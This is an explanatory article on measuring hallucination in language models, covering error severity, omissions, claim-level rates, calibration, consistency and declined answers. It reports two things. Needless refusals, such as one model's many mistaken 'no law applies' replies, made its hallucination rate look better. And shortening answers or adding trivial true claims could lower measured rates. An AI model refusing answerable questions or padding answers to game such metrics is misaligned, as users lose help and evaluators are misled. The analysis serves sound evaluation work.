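A summary could be mostly faithful to the legal text and still do harm, since one wrong deadline could lose someone a case. Some medical studies rate harm directly. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7 for errors in summaries by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. A hospital would need to know about those three even though the mean is reassuring, so testers should publish the number of errors at each level as well as the mean.

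The simplest measure is to have annotators mark each incorrect answer as minor or major, based on what would probably happen if the user acted on it. If 20 of the 50 incorrect answers in the 200-answer example were major, the rate of major errors would be 20/200 = 10%. A company could also give major errors a higher penalty.

### Partly true answers

A right answer with a false detail usually ends up as either fully correct or fully incorrect. Because HalluScore's annotators marked the false details in right answers separately, Alansari and Luqman could count them. False details appeared in about 1% of answers from most models, including GPT-5, 3% from Claude Opus 4 and 4% from Grok 4. (The paper gives 0.03% for Claude Opus 4, but a single answer out of 827 is already 0.12%, so 0.03 must be a proportion.)

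These figures are low partly because the prompt asked for brief answers without details. Claude Opus 4 still averaged 25 words per answer, compared with 8 for GPT-5. Alansari and Luqman suggest that longer answers have more room for unsupported details. Most of the false details were numbers or names.

Annotators recorded a false detail only in answers they hadn't already labelled as hallucinations. About a third of Grok 4's answers were in that group, so the 4% of all its answers that were marked as having a false detail is about 12% of the answers that could have been marked. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4 is about 5%. A weak model can therefore have a low rate of answers with a false detail because most of its answers are entirely wrong.

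Dividing by the number of correct answers is better. Suppose 15 of the 120 correct answers in the 200-answer example contain a false detail. Then 15/120 = 12.5% of the correct answers are partly false, and 105/200 = 52.5% of all answers are correct throughout. Publishing the 52.5% beside the factual accuracy of 60% shows readers how much the labelling rule matters.

### Omissions

A response can mislead by leaving something out even if all its claims are true, and checking it for false claims would not reveal the problem. For example, the tenant in Los Angeles might be told that the landlord has 21 days to return the deposit, but not that the landlord may make deductions and must itemise them.

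*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes this problem in current chatbots. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, without mentioning that some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

To measure omissions, annotators need to know what a response should contain. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot lists of arguments for and against positions on subjects such as abortion. The chatbot had to present every argument on the lists and add no others, so an added argument counted as a hallucination and a missing one as a coverage error.

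Ten outside annotators checked 274 of the responses, with five people judging each one. Their majority verdict matched the researchers' labels on 90% of responses for hallucinations and 94% for coverage errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with more than two annotators, was 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for coverage errors. People can therefore label omissions at least as consistently as hallucinations when they have a list to check against. Agreement was much lower on ambiguous errors, such as leaving out only part of an argument.

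Most factual tests don't come with such a list, so testers have to write one. For each question, they can list the facts that a good answer must include, preferably before anyone reads the responses, because a fluent response can make its own selection of facts seem complete. The omission rate is then

(essential facts missing from the responses)/(all essential facts on the lists).

If 50 questions have four essential facts each and the responses leave out 30 of the 200, the omission rate is 15%. To check whether annotators notice omissions, testers can use a method that Chang and colleagues developed to train automatic detectors. After a chatbot had written its response, Chang and colleagues added an argument to the list the response was supposed to cover, so they knew which argument was missing.

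#### Omissions in medical summaries

Doctors have found omissions more often than hallucinations in several studies of medical summaries. Kornblith reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. Only 33% had no errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of clinical notes in which Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In a study reported by TechTarget, physicians found omissions in 25% of 100 hospital discharge summaries and hallucinations in 2%.

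Omissions are often harmless. The physicians in the TechTarget article rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Severity labels are therefore as useful for omissions as for false claims.

*Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a September 2026 study of 706 summaries from Epic IP Insights, an AI tool that summarises patient records, in a group of seven hospitals. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, a different sign of incomplete answers.

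Yesil Science calls this "cherry-picking", but the figure shows only a risk of omission. Patient notes repeat a lot of information, so a summary based on a few of them could contain everything important. To find out, doctors would have to list the essential facts in the full record and look for them in the summary.

### Long answers

If annotators give each response a single label and one false claim makes it incorrect, longer responses will look less accurate. Suppose each claim has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is

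1 − (1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 2% per claim, this gives:

| Claims in the response | Share of responses with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |

A model that writes 40 claims per response would need an error rate of 0.5% per claim to match the 18% hallucination rate of a model that writes ten. A developer could therefore lower the hallucination rate by shortening the model's replies, even if its claims were no more accurate.

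Errors aren't usually independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong at once. If every response makes 40 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of responses with an error could be anywhere from 2% to 80%. It would be 2% if the claims in each response were always all right or all wrong, and 80% (40 × 2%) if no response had more than one error. So neither the error rate per claim nor the share of responses with an error can replace the other.

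#### Counting claims

Annotators count claims by dividing a response into statements they can check separately. "Mary Shelley, who was born in London, published *Frankenstein* in 1818" contains at least two claims, one about her birthplace and one about the book. Annotators label each claim, and the testers divide the number of false claims by the total.

The Epic IP Insights study used this method with an automatic detector, which flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinated. The average summary had about 60 claims, seven of them flagged. If the flags were independent, more than 99.9% of the summaries would contain at least one, so a single label for whether each summary contained a hallucination would have been the same for nearly all of them.

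The 11.79% comes from a detector rather than a human count. Physicians checked the detector on 295 claims from five summaries and agreed with it on 96.95%. If the detector disagreed with physicians equally often on the other summaries, the true rate would be between about 8.7% and 14.8%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to be confident in that assumption, since claims from the same summary tend to be alike.

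When the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by adding obvious facts. If one of ten claims is false, the rate is 10%, but adding ten true, trivial claims would reduce it to 5% without helping the reader. The rate also depends on how finely annotators divide the text into claims, so their instructions need examples of where to split a sentence.

Labeling each claim separately can miss errors in how the claims fit together. Chang and colleagues found responses that presented arguments for a position as arguments against it. An annotator who checked only whether each argument came from the list would have found no mistake. "The patient took the drug and developed a rash" may wrongly suggest that the drug caused the rash, even if both claims are true.

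Testers also have to decide whether every claim or every response counts equally. Suppose one response has two claims, another has 98, and each contains one false claim. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 2/100 = 2%, while averaging the two responses' rates (50% and about 1%) gives 25.5%. Pooling gives the long response much more influence. For long answers, it is best to publish the pooled rate, the share of responses with at least one false claim, and the average number of claims per response.

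### Confidence

The hallucination rate counts "It was definitely Jane Austen" and "It may have been Jane Austen" the same way unless the labelling rules distinguish them, as HalluScore's do. A hedge like "may have been" is useful only if the model uses it when its answer is less likely to be correct. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct.

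Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. First, they prompted each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. They grouped the answers into 15 confidence ranges and compared the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in each. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but every model's stated confidence was consistently too high.

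Their other method measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, rather than by its self-reports. They asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most common answer, and compared its frequency with how often answers of that frequency were correct. If a calibrated model gives the same answer in 60 of 100 runs, that answer should have about a 60% chance of being right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the models tested, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal.

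By both methods, the larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions. These are results from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

In the legal study, Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and evaluated only the most common response. Responses that came up more often were less likely to contain hallucinations. The rank correlation between a response's frequency and the hallucination rate was −0.89 for all three models together and −0.60 for GPT-4o alone, where −1 would mean that the rate fell with every increase in frequency.

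Asking a question 100 times costs 100 times as much as asking it once, and the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Stated confidence is much cheaper to collect. Suppose the model in the 200-answer example gives a confidence for each of its 170 judged answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 60% | 70 | 40 | 57% |

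The model is overconfident by ten points on the first group and about three on the second. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 7.1 points. This average is called the expected calibration error. Another model with the same 120 correct and 50 incorrect answers could give a confidence of 95% for every answer. It would have the same three rates as the first model, but its calibration error would be 24.4 points.

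A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. One that said "71% confident" after every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated here, since 120/170 = 70.6%. It helps to also report how many wrong answers the model gave with high confidence, because users are least likely to check these. In the table, 20 answers with 90% confidence were wrong, or 10% of all 200.

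### Consistency

Most tests collect one answer per question, so two models can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model always answers the same 120 of 200 questions correctly, while another has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. Both have an expected accuracy of 60% per run. Over five runs, the first model answers 120 questions correctly every time, while the second is expected to do so for only about 16 (0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8% of the 200).

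Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related ones. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt, but they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families when every run of every prompt in a family had to be right. All five could solve every family when given several attempts, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

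In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, 92.4%. Another model scored only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly all the families when given several attempts.

A lower score is partly due to arithmetic. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 answers (four runs of four prompts) right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain families. Someone who uses a model repeatedly for the same task may therefore find it either very dependable or persistently unreliable.

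These results probably overstate how inconsistent the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, a task that a test of written factual questions wouldn't include.

Full Fact tracked changes over a longer period, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, including questions on contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. People then labelled the repeated responses to 22 of the questions against five criteria. One was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was worded differently. The chatbots were reliable on many questions but clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

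A chatbot can be consistent but out of date, for example if it repeats an old benefit rate every day. Some chatbots in the same study presented outdated information as current. The answer should change when a rule changes, so annotators have to check repeated responses against a reference answer for the right date.

When researchers regenerated 385 of the Epic IP Insights summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two summaries can differ and both be accurate, because they can select different facts from a long record. But a doctor who relies on one may not see a fact that the other would have included.

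For short factual questions, testers can ask the model each of 50 randomly chosen questions four times and report how many it got right every time, sometimes, and never. This shows how much users can rely on a particular answer.

### The usefulness of declined answers

The missing rate counts all declined answers equally, whether declining was the best possible response, a needless refusal or something in between. Under SimpleQA's rules, "I don't know" and a reply that tells the user to look the answer up online are both "not attempted". CRAG also counts a request to clarify the question as missing. If the question is vague, as some were for the Wandbot support assistant, asking what the user means may be more helpful than any answer.

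The legal study shows how much unchecked refusals can affect a comparison between models. Models could reply that no written law applied, and the lawyers labeled these replies separately without judging whether they were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this reply 75 times out of 300, GPT-4o 10 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet once.

Gemini found no law for 25 of the 100 Los Angeles scenarios, and many of those replies were probably mistaken. GPT-4o gave an accurate or mostly accurate summary of a law for 86 of the same 100 scenarios, which must include at least 11 of those 25.

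The "no law" replies also made Gemini look better. Its hallucination rate over all 300 responses was 53%, between GPT-4o's 52% and Claude's 56%. Without those replies, Gemini's rate rises to 71%, while GPT-4o's rises only to 54% and Claude's stays at 56%.

Refusing to answer can also be too crude when a question has no single right answer. Chang and colleagues argue that canned refusals to discuss controversial topics make a chatbot less useful on subjects that may matter a lot to people. Their chatbot presented arguments from both sides instead. Annotators would struggle to label such a response correct or incorrect, but they can check whether it represents the arguments fairly and completely.

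For each declined answer, testers can check whether the model could have answered correctly and whether it gave the user a useful next step. To check whether it could have answered, they can ask the model for its best guess in a separate run, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. A lucky guess may make a justified refusal look needless, so several runs are better than one. To check for a useful next step, annotators can judge whether the reply names a source, a suitable expert or the information the model lacks.

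Suppose the model in the 200-answer example could have answered 6 of the 18 questions it declined, and gave a useful next step for 7 of the other 12. The 9% missing rate from declined answers then consists of 3% needless refusals, 3.5% justified and helpful refusals, and 2.5% justified but unhelpful ones. A developer would want to reduce the needless and unhelpful refusals but not the helpful ones.

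Users' behaviour is another measure of answer quality. In the study described by TechTarget, physicians used the AI-generated summary in their final documentation in 57% of cases. Yesil Science reports that 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed in the Epic IP Insights study found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. An accurate answer saves less time if users feel they have to verify it.

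### Why simple labels are still useful

Every extra measure takes time and requires more judgement. The researchers used a detector on the Epic IP Insights summaries because labelling them by hand would have meant checking more than 40,000 claims. Wei and colleagues limited SimpleQA to short questions with a single answer because long responses are much harder to check. SimpleQA alone therefore can't show whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

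Simple labels are also easier to compare across studies. The legal study uses two levels of severity, while the study of emergency summaries uses a harm scale that goes up to 7, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Correct, incorrect and unsure mean roughly the same thing in many studies, and the written rules usually show any differences. If testers keep the questions, prompt and rules the same, they can repeat a test every few months to see whether the hallucination rate has fallen. Readers with no training in statistics can understand the result.

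Testers can keep the three labels and add one follow-up question that depends on the label. For an incorrect answer, annotators record how serious the mistake is. For a correct one, they record whether it contains a false detail or leaves out an essential fact, and for a declined one, whether it helps the user. In the 200-answer example, the 50 incorrect, 120 correct and 18 declined answers would require 188 follow-up questions. If that is too expensive, testers can ask the questions about a random sample of each group.
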